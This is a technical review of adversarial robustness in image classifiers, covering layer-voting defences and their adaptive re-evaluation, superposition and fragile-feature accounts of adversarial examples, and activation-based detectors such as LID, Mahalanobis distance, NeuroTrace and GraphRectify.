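Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the logits (2, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 20). The average is (1.67, 7), so the last layer's large logit makes the prediction "car". Step 1 changes the logits to (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and step 2 changes nothing. With only three layers, it makes sense to take each class's second-highest value, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so the prediction is "dog".

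Adding the layer vote to a network that looks at four noisy copies of the image at different resolutions improved its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255. The vote raised accuracy from 41.4% to 53.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.0% to 46.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Combining three such models gave 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100, close to or above the best published defences, without adversarial training.

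Most of this gain disappeared under later testing. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and built an adaptive attack. Each row after PGD adds a change to the attack in the row above. The figures are the percentage of 100 test images the model still classified correctly.

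| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attack a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Average gradients over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The defence had suffered from gradient masking. Its random noise made the loss very uneven, and CrossMax made the gradients misleading. Zhang and colleagues avoided the second problem by replacing CrossMax with a plain average while they built the adversarial images, then testing those images on the real defence. (An earlier version of their evaluation contained wrong results, because a bug allowed perturbations larger than the budget. The table gives the corrected figures.)

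The test shows that decoupling gives little protection, but it covered the whole defence, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 11–14% comes from the vote. An attack on one layer may not affect the others, but an attacker who includes all the layers in the objective can usually fool enough of them within the same budget.

This also casts doubt on a simpler voting defence by Sun and colleagues. A detector first picks out suspicious images, and blocks 2, 3 and 4 of the network then vote on their class with equal weight. Accuracy under the AutoPGD attack rose from 4.9% to 44.2% on ResNet-20 and to 46.1% on ResNet-18, while clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 82.8% and 80.0%. Adversarial training gave 52.9% and 50.7% under attack, respectively. But AutoPGD targeted the network's final output, which the vote does not use, and the researchers chose the voting blocks by their accuracy under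 that attack. Attacking the three blocks directly would be a fairer test.

### Superposition

The layer-by-layer results show where the wrong class appears, but not why such a small change to the pixels can produce it. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern that the network represents as a direction in the layer's activation space. When there are more features than neurons, these directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

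Let feature $i$ have activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length one. The layer representation $h$ and the reading of feature $j$ are then

$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The last sum is the interference, which usually stays small because few features are active at once on real inputs. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, in combinations that never occur naturally, so that their small effects add up.

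For example, suppose two hidden neurons must represent the evidence for three classes, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.7, −0.7), and the true class is the one with the most evidence. For the evidence (0.5, 0.55, 0), the layer representation is (0.5, 0.55) and class 2 has the highest reading. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.1 changes the representation to (0.57, 0.48). The readings become 0.57, 0.48 and 0.06, so the network predicts class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

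How the directions are arranged matters, as well as how many there are. If the third direction were (0.7, 0.7), raising the evidence for class 3 would add the same amount to the first two readings and leave the gap between them unchanged.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on networks of this kind. To raise class $k$ over class $j$ within an $L_2$ budget, the attacker should change each input $i$ in proportion to $v_i\cdot(v_k-v_j)$. To raise class 1 over class 2 in the example, the changes are in the proportions 1, −1 and 1.4, so the attack changes the third input most, even though it belongs to neither class. In small trained networks, the perturbations found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

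*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) links adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Small networks were trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden neurons and reconstruct them. When features were rarely active, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness affect each other in these networks.

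Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and approximate each layer representation as a sum of a few of them. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks have less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and they could not change the superposition in a ResNet to see whether its robustness changed.

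### Counting active features

If attacks work through interference, they should activate extra features. Gorton and Lewis counted the active dictionary features in ResNet-18 on 100,000 images for each condition.

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Block group 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.3 |
| Block group 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.2 |
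| Block group 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.4 |
| Block group 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

FGSM and PGD have opposite patterns. FGSM raises the count most in the early layers and by only 2% in the last group, where PGD raises it by a factor of 2.8. The network and the measurement are the same for both attacks, so this is good evidence that the choice of attack affects which layers change. A study that used only FGSM would have found almost nothing unusual in the last group.

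Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD, which takes many steps, is better at exploiting the interference that builds up through the layers. There are other possible explanations. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may need more features to reconstruct any unusual representation, whatever the cause. PGD may also produce larger activations, which would push more features above zero.

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation would be a useful control. Stevinson and colleagues included this control when they compared autoencoder features in a CLIP vision transformer, but they present that work as exploratory. They did check that the autoencoder preserved the attack. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction restored the right label for only 1–2% of attacked images at three earlier layers, and for 11% at the last layer tested.

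### Fragile features

Gorton and Lewis chose their title as a reply to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the data. Their definition of a feature is broader, and covers any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0,$$

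and robustly useful if it stays positively correlated with the label after the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

Suppose a faint texture makes certain pixels 0.01 brighter on average in images of dogs and 0.01 darker in images of cats. A classifier that adds up thousands of pixels can use this texture, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse it. The texture is a fragile feature, meaning that it helps predict the class but is easy to change. Ordinary training reinforces any useful feature, so the network learns fragile ones too.

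Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes.

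In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used the same kind of objective as Sabour and colleagues' imitation attack. They started from unrelated images and changed them until their activations in the last hidden layer matched those of the training images. Ordinary training on the new images produced a fairly robust classifier when the activations came from an adversarially trained network, but an accurate classifier with almost no robustness when they came from an ordinary network.

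Fragile features are more useful in some kinds of training than in others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made similar datasets from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With labelled training, the fragile features gave 64.5% of the accuracy of natural images. With contrastive learning, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same image, they gave only 7.4%, compared with 77.5% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They also found that the supposedly robust datasets gave little robustness against stronger attacks.

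### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The explanations are partly compatible. Gorton and Lewis argue that the mislabelled images work as training data because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues also accept other causes, and cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran built without fragile features.

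The most direct test is to change the amount of interference while keeping the data the same. Reducing interference should make the network more robust if interference is the main cause, but should make little difference if the main cause is fragile features in the data.

Stevinson and colleagues' results from small networks support interference as an explanation for adversarial examples. The networks had to pick the class with the most evidence. When they had as many hidden neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden neurons, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. But the inputs are the evidence itself, so the data contain no faint textures for a network to learn.

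They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the output. The table compares the narrowest and widest versions. Interference is the average absolute cosine between the weight vectors of different classes. The attack is PGD with a budget of 2/255.

| Width of the layer | Interference | Match with predicted attack | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5 |
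| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8 |

The third column is the correlation between an attack's effects on the remaining classes and the effects predicted from interference. When the layer is narrow, interference predicts the form of an attack well, but reducing interference to a fifth left the network almost as easy to fool. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed flat. Stevinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that a lack of capacity isn't the cause of the vulnerability. The same figures are also evidence against interference between the classes in the last layer as the main cause. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, and nobody has yet removed it from a real classifier.

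Another test is whether attacks transfer between networks. In the small networks, attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the data had forced different networks into nearly the same arrangement of features, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements were free to vary. For real images, one could train two networks on the same photographs but with different arrangements of features, then train the second on mislabelled images made by attacking the first. The second network should still learn to classify ordinary images if the perturbations contain fragile features of the photographs, but it should learn little if they only exploit the first network's arrangement.

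## Detecting adversarial inputs from abnormal activations

An attacked input may produce hidden activations unlike those of ordinary inputs, and several detectors rely on this difference. If a network labels a photograph "cat" but the activations are unlike those for known cat photographs, the detector flags the input as abnormal for its predicted class.

### Abnormal, uncertain and unfamiliar inputs

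Abnormality depends on how well an input fits the class that the network chose, while confidence depends on how the classes compare with one another. In the simplified Iris example, where the densities of the second and third species centre on 3 and 6, an activation of 4.5 fits both equally well. It gives no basis for choosing between them, but it isn't especially rare in either. The activation of 12 strongly favours the third species, although almost no real flower would produce it.

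Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured uncertainty and abnormality separately. To measure uncertainty, they ran the network 50 times with a random half of some layers' neurons switched off and recorded how much the output varied. To measure abnormality, they estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer. They then attacked CIFAR-10 images with two versions of BIM, also known as I-FGSM. The version that stopped as soon as the label changed raised uncertainty for 83.4% of images and lowered density for 76.4%. The version that continued well past that point lowered density for 98.8% of images but raised uncertainty for only 4.0%, so a detector that used only uncertainty would have missed nearly all of them.

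Inputs that haven't been tampered with can also produce abnormal activations, for example when a network trained only on cats and dogs is shown a fox. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, tuned a detector using only ordinary CIFAR-10 images and FGSM examples. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it also flagged 75.8% of unaltered photographs of house numbers. This is useful for rejecting anything the network can't handle, but it means that abnormal activations are not proof of an attack.

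### Reading a detection rate

Most detectors produce a score and flag every input whose score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-adversarial inputs flagged. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. It equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of adversarial-clean pairs.

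A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks when its false-positive rate is kept low. If scores for clean and adversarial images are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 85.5% catches about 44% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and only about 20% at 1%. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms for every million clean images.

### Density in the last hidden layer

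Feinman and colleagues' density score adds up the closeness of the input to every training image of the predicted class $t$:

$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer's representation, $X_t$ is the set of training images in class $t$, and $\sigma$ is the bandwidth. Only close neighbours add much to the score. With a bandwidth of 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.78, and one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.0001.

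Unlike van der Blij, Feinman and colleagues don't divide each class's density by the total, so an input far from every class, like the Iris activation of 12, gets a low score. They also treat the layer as a single vector, so the score can detect unusual combinations of activations.

The density score works best when the adversarial input lies far from the training images of the wrong class. If the input lies close to them and near the boundary between classes, its density may look normal, but uncertainty should be high. The hardest inputs to detect lie close to the wrong class and far from any boundary, where neither measure helps much. Feinman and colleagues combined the two measures with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability.

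The bandwidth needs tuning for each dataset. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found that the best value was 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 3.79 on MNIST.

### Nearest neighbours in every layer

A detector can also look at the labels of nearby training images. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, find the $k$ training images closest to the input in each layer, $N_l(x)$, and count those whose label $y_i$ differs from the predicted class $\hat y$:

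$$\alpha(x)=\sum_l\big|\{i\in N_l(x): y_i\neq\hat y\}\big|.$$

The method decides whether a count is unusually high by comparing it with the counts for a calibration set of held-out images, as *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) describes. The prediction's credibility is the share of calibration images with a count at least as high.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it "school bus", and the detector uses five neighbours in each of three layers. In the first layer all five are pandas, in the second four are pandas and one is a bus, and in the third all five are buses. Nine of the 15 neighbours don't match the prediction. If two of 100 calibration images have nine or more neighbours that don't match, the credibility is 0.02.

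This approach benefits from any layer that still represents the true class after an attack. But it counts the neighbours' labels and ignores their distances, so it can miss an input that is far even from its nearest neighbours. For example, the nearest neighbours of the Iris activation of 12 would nearly all belong to the third species, so the count would look normal.

Papernot and McDaniel report credibility scores below 10% for images that they had geometrically transformed or taken from classes outside the training set. The network's softmax confidence on such images was 20% to 50%.

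### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues looked at how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours. In a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore indicates the dimension of the data around a point, which is called the local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. For an input whose $k$ nearest neighbours lie at distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$, the estimate is

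$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

An input has a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) when its neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it, which tends to happen when the input lies slightly to one side of the data. For example, neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 8.5.

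Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because a perturbation can move in any direction, while natural images vary in relatively few. The neighbours of an adversarial input may also come from several classes. To show how LID differs from density, Ma and colleagues compare two points with the same kernel density (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours (0.19). The normal point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

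The detector calculates an LID for every layer and combines the values with logistic regression. To save time, it compares each input with a random batch of 100 training images. The calculation does not use the predicted class, so LID measures whether an input is unlike the training data in general, rather than whether an image classified as a cat is unlike other cats.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance ignores the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two neurons have an average activation of 5 on images of cats, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

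$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean $\mu$ is $(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, which for deviations $a$ and $b$ is $(a^2-1.8ab+b^2)/0.19$. The two distances disagree about which of these inputs is stranger:

| Activations | Deviation from the mean | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
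|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (6, 4) | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The second input is closer to the average cat, and each of its activations is unremarkable on its own. It is abnormal because one neuron's activation has gone up while the other's has gone down. Separate densities for each neuron would not detect this.

Lee and colleagues calculate the mean $\mu_{l,c}$ of every class at layer $l$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ shared by all classes. The layer's score is

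$$M_l(x)=\max_c\,-\big(f_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big)^\top\Sigma_l^{-1}\big(f_l(x)-\mu_{l,c}\big),$$

so an input close to some class gets a score near zero and an abnormal one gets a large negative score. Before recording the score, the method nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises it, which Lee and colleagues found made honest and abnormal inputs easier to separate. Logistic regression then learns how much weight each layer's score should get.

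The formula uses the nearest class at each layer, which may not be the predicted class. This hardly matters at the last hidden layer, because choosing the nearest class there was about as accurate as the network's own output. It matters more in a middle layer, where an image of a dog that the network labels "car" may still look like a typical dog. The image would get a good score at that layer, even though the mismatch between the nearest class, dog, and the predicted class, car, reveals the attack.

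Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance may not need separate classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without them detected adversarial examples about as well as the original. Some of what these detectors pick up must therefore be abnormality that doesn't depend on the label the network gave.

### The original results

The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for detectors trained on the same attacks used to test them. The figures don't correspond to any particular false-positive rate.

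| Detector | Network | FGSM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | 72.2 | 92.2 |
| LID, Ma and colleagues | 12-layer convolutional | 82.4 | 98.9 |
| LID, rerun by Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 99.7 | 82.2 |
| Mahalanobis, Lee and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 99.9 | 95.8 |

In their introduction, Lee and colleagues say they detected 95.8% of C&W examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. In their results table and the accompanying text, they report 95.8 as the AUROC, which is a much weaker claim.

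LID's results show how much these figures depend on the setup. LID was much better at detecting C&W than FGSM on the 12-layer network, but better at detecting FGSM on ResNet-34. The two papers used different attack settings as well as different networks, so it's hard to say which caused the reversal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the largest change to a pixel was on average about three times as big for FGSM as for C&W, which would make FGSM easier to detect. Feinman and colleagues also used a version of C&W that changes few pixels, while the others limited the $L_2$ distance.

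Feinman and colleagues' combined detector reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10 across all their attacks. Feinman's and Ma's groups both included noisy images in the non-adversarial set, using about as much random noise as the attacks had added. This is a good control, because a detector that flagged any disturbed image would have done badly.

### NeuroTrace

Newer detectors try to use the relationships between layers. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, April 2026) turns each run of a network into a graph. The nodes are channels or neurons, each described by the average, size and sparsity of its activations, and *NeuroTrace* removes nodes with weak activations. The edges show which activations feed into which, and carry the network's weights. A graph neural network, which updates each node using its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph as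 benign or adversarial.

They tested this on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and a version of AutoPGD) and three black-box ones (Square, SPSA and SIA). Detectors trained separately for each attack had true-positive rates between 89% and 99% at a 1% false-positive rate. In two further tests on malware classifiers, each with a single attack, adversarial and clean inputs were perfectly separated.

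These rates are high for a strict threshold, but the test was easier because the attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and changes of that size can be plainly visible. The test sets were also small, with 200 non-adversarial images each, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two false alarms.

In six harder tests, the detector was trained on white-box attacks and tested on black-box ones, or the reverse. It caught at least 93.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate in every test. But all the percentages from these tests are consistent with a sample of just 30 honest and 30 adversarial images, and with 30 honest images, a 1% false positive rate can only mean there were no false alarms.

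It's also unclear how much the graph contributes. Its edge weights are the same for every input, so an attack can show up only in the node measurements and in which nodes survive. A simpler classifier given the same measurements might do as well, and Ben Hmida and colleagues list separating these contributions as future work. NeuroTrace beat CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, by 99.75% to 90.09% on PGD, but it had trained on examples of the attack, while CIGA uses one-class classifiers, which learn a single category and flag anything outside it.

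Extracting a graph from ResNet-20 took 16 to 21 seconds per image on average, so for now the method suits investigations after the fact better than live screening.

### GraphRectify

A detector built on one network's activations is of little use once its owner replaces the network, because the new activations mean something different. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to transfer such a detector to the new network.

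Their detector takes activations from four stages of the network and converts each stage into a vector of 128 numbers. These vectors are the nodes of a small graph, and two nodes have a strong link when their vectors point in similar directions. A graph network combines them into a score. When the classifier changes, the graph network stays fixed. Training produces new conversion layers and a correction for each node:

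$$\tilde v_i=v_i+0.1\tanh\big(R_i(v_i,u_i)\big).$$

Here $v_i$ comes from the new network, $u_i$ comes from the old network given the same image, and $R_i$ is a small trained network. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the correction can't change any number by more than 0.1. The old network must still run to supply $u_i$, which adds computation to every prediction.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved detectors between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of small photographs. They trained the detectors on PGD examples and tested them on FGSM, PGD and variants of AutoPGD and C&W, with a budget of 8/255. All four attacks were designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. The table shows the average AUROC.

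| Method | All tests | Move to MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector reused without further training | 29.9 | 14.1 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| GraphRectify without the correction | 81.9 | 71.7 |
| GraphRectify | 87.7 | 85.0 |

The first row is a weak baseline because the reused detector had randomly initialised, untrained conversion layers wherever the two networks' stages differed in size. The detector's AUROC is below 50% partly because the attacks pushed its scores down.

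The comparison with training from scratch is more informative. GraphRectify was better on average when it had at least 5% of the new network's training data. With 1% it was worse, at 76.4% against 78.9%, which is a weakness in a method meant to save effort. It kept its lead when all the data were available, so needing fewer examples doesn't fully explain its advantage. The advantage may come from having information about each image from a second network, or the attacks may have been weaker against GraphRectify. During training, GraphRectify treats $u_i$ as a constant. If the attacks' gradients did the same, they missed one of the ways that changing the image affects the score.

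### Training with activation signatures

*Learning to Verify*, a November paper by the same researchers (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), takes a different approach. It uses hidden activations only while training the detector, a second classifier called the verifier. The detection score is $1-p_{\hat y}(x)$, where $p_{\hat y}(x)$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to the first classifier's prediction. If the first classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9.

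One method builds a signature for each class from up to 256 late-layer activations that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. The signature records the typical values of these activations on real members and how much they vary. Training then generates difficult examples that fool the classifier, mislead the verifier and have activations close to the target class's signature. The verifier learns to give these examples their original labels.

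The verifier was tested on ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with attacks that targeted both the classifier and the verifier. Training used PGD, and the tests added AutoPGD, AutoAttack examples refined against the verifier, and a C&W attack with an $L_2$ budget of 3. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the verifier had an AUROC of 79.1% and caught 38.8% of successful attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, and 21.5% at 1%. Results for the other two $L_\infty$ attacks, AutoPGD and AutoAttack, were almost the same. Against C&W at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 62.0% on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN.

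The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but didn't help detection. Removing them raised the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 to 83.2%. Nearly all of the detection performance came from training against attacks on the verifier itself. In a separate comparison, removing that training cut the AUROC from 81.7% to 1.0%. The result is therefore better evidence for a form of adversarial training than for activation signatures.

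### Detection under channel noise

Some small devices, such as cameras, run only the first few layers of a network and send the activations to a server that runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the transmission can alter the activations without touching the image. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (March 2026), Yousefi and Debroy tried to detect such tampering when the wireless link also adds bursts of noise.

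Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations into 128 numbers and then reconstructs them. It is trained only on transmissions that haven't been tampered with, so altered activations should be harder to reconstruct and should have an unusual compressed form. A simple detector based on these two signs had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on a clean link and 30.1% on a noisy one. Yet even noise that the researchers class as severe lowered the accuracy of the VGG19 classifier by less than a percentage point. In this setting abnormal activations are usually harmless, so a detector needs some way to allow for them.

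The solution relies on the fact that bursts affect only a few activations, but by a large amount. If $R_i$ is the reconstruction error of activation $i$, the median absolute deviation is

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\big|R_i-\operatorname{median}(R)\big|.$$

For errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, the average is 21.6, but the median is 2 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1, because the one huge error barely affects either of them. The full detector adds the median and the MAD to the two original signs, then draws a boundary around the values that legitimate transmissions produce.

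Yousefi and Debroy tested the method on CIFAR-100 with VGG19, AlexNet and MobileNet. For a strong attack on layer 20 of VGG19, the AUROC was 81.5% under moderate noise, compared with 44.3% without the two extra measures. Under severe noise, it was 55.5%, not much better than guessing.

The attack also uses an autoencoder, which compresses the activations, blends them with those of a chosen target, and reconstructs the result. On layer 20 of MobileNet, the attack caused errors 97% of the time even with no blending, so passing the activations through the autoencoder was enough to cause them. The detector may therefore be responding to poor reconstruction more than to any push towards another class.

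### Which layers carry the signal

The best depth for detection varied across tests. In Ma and colleagues' 12-layer network, LID separated C&W examples from non-adversarial images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and best at the softmax output. Lee and colleagues found that early layers of a DenseNet were often better than the last for detecting DeepFool, whose minimal changes may leave little trace near the output. In Yousefi and Debroy's tests under severe noise, the AUROC on VGG19 was over 99% at layers 12, 16 and 18 but 55.5% at layer 20. On MobileNet under extreme noise, it was 61.9% at layer 20 and 94.3% at layer 40.

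The best layer to measure seems to depend on the network, the score and the attack. This is consistent with Gorton and Lewis's finding that FGSM and PGD activate extra features at different depths. Most of these detectors measure several layers and learn a weight for each, but weights learned from one attack may not suit another.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

The table shows the AUROC that Lee and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, first for detectors trained on the attack being tested and then for detectors trained only on FGSM.

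| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and softmax confidence | 82.3 → 16.2 | 81.1 → 76.8 | 55.9 → 56.3 |
| LID | 96.3 → 95.4 | 88.5 → 71.9 | 82.2 → 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.6 → 98.9 | 91.6 → 78.1 | 95.8 → 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector performed well on BIM and C&W but lost over 13 points on DeepFool. The detector in the first row fell to 16.2%, which means that it scored most BIM examples as less likely to be adversarial than clean images. It had probably learned from FGSM to treat low confidence as a sign of attack, while BIM can produce very confident mistakes. Ma and colleagues give a similar explanation for a detector based only on uncertainty, whose AUROC was 2.65% on the version of BIM that continues past the class boundary.

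Detectors can also miss adversarial examples made to attack another network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found LID ineffective against such transferred examples.

Among the newer designs, only the channel-noise detector was trained without any adversarial examples. NeuroTrace's headline rates come from attacks it was trained on. GraphRectify and the verifier were trained on PGD alone, so their results on other attacks are a better guide to performance on new ones. Their AUROCs are lower than NeuroTrace's, but the figures aren't directly comparable because their attackers had a much smaller budget and were trying to evade the detector.

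### Moving to another network

The four older scores can in principle work on any classifier. The defender runs the training images through the new network and recalculates the densities, neighbours or class means. If a score uses learned layer weights, the defender also needs new adversarial examples to relearn them. A score may still perform very differently on the new network, as LID did on ResNet-34.

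Ben Hmida and colleagues applied NeuroTrace to three classifiers but didn't test whether a detector trained on one would work on another. The channel-noise method trains a separate autoencoder for every combination of network and layer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far repeated the verifier's whole training procedure on a DenseNet-121 and again found that signatures helped clean accuracy and hurt detection. GraphRectify is the only one of the four that reuses a trained detector on a new architecture, and it still needs labelled images and fresh attacks on the new network. It was tested only on convolutional networks, so it's unknown whether the same detector could be reused on a vision transformer.

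## How far activation-based detection can be trusted

If a detector catches 95% of today's attacks, that is evidence only about the kinds of inputs those attacks produce. It does not show that adversarial inputs are abnormal by nature, so the detector may miss future attacks.

A vast number of images lie within the perturbation budget around a photograph, and the network may mislabel many of them, but an attack returns only one. FGSM, PGD and C&W in their usual forms optimise only the output loss, so their effect on the hidden activations is a by-product. Adversarial inputs are abnormal by nature only if every mislabelled image within the budget has unusual activations.

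The imitation attacks show that adversarial images don't always have abnormal activations. Sabour and colleagues' ordinary adversarial examples fitted poorly among the activations of real images, but the images they made to copy a guide image's activations fitted well. The abnormality therefore came from what the attack optimised. This doesn't prove that every detector will fail, because the copies matched a guide at one layer and a detector can measure several. The only way to find out whether a particular detector fails is to test it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

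### Adaptive evaluation

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and found that an attacker who took the detector into account could evade every one of them, usually with little or no extra change to the image. They proposed that anyone who designs a detector should test it against three attackers:

1. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier.
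2. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
3. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

Testing in this order saves work because the third test is informative only for detectors that pass the first and fail the second. A detector that fails the first test will also fail the other two, since those attackers could use the same attack, and one that passes the second will also pass the third, since the third attacker knows less than the second.

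Carlini and Wagner also advise using a strong attack even in the first test. They warn against relying on MNIST alone because results on handwritten digits may not hold for photographs.

These tests are better at exposing weak detectors than at confirming strong ones, because one successful attack proves that a detector can be evaded, while a failed attack may only mean that the tester designed the attack badly. It would help to be able to judge a claimed detection rate without finding the best attack.

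### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) treats the classifier and detector as a single system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

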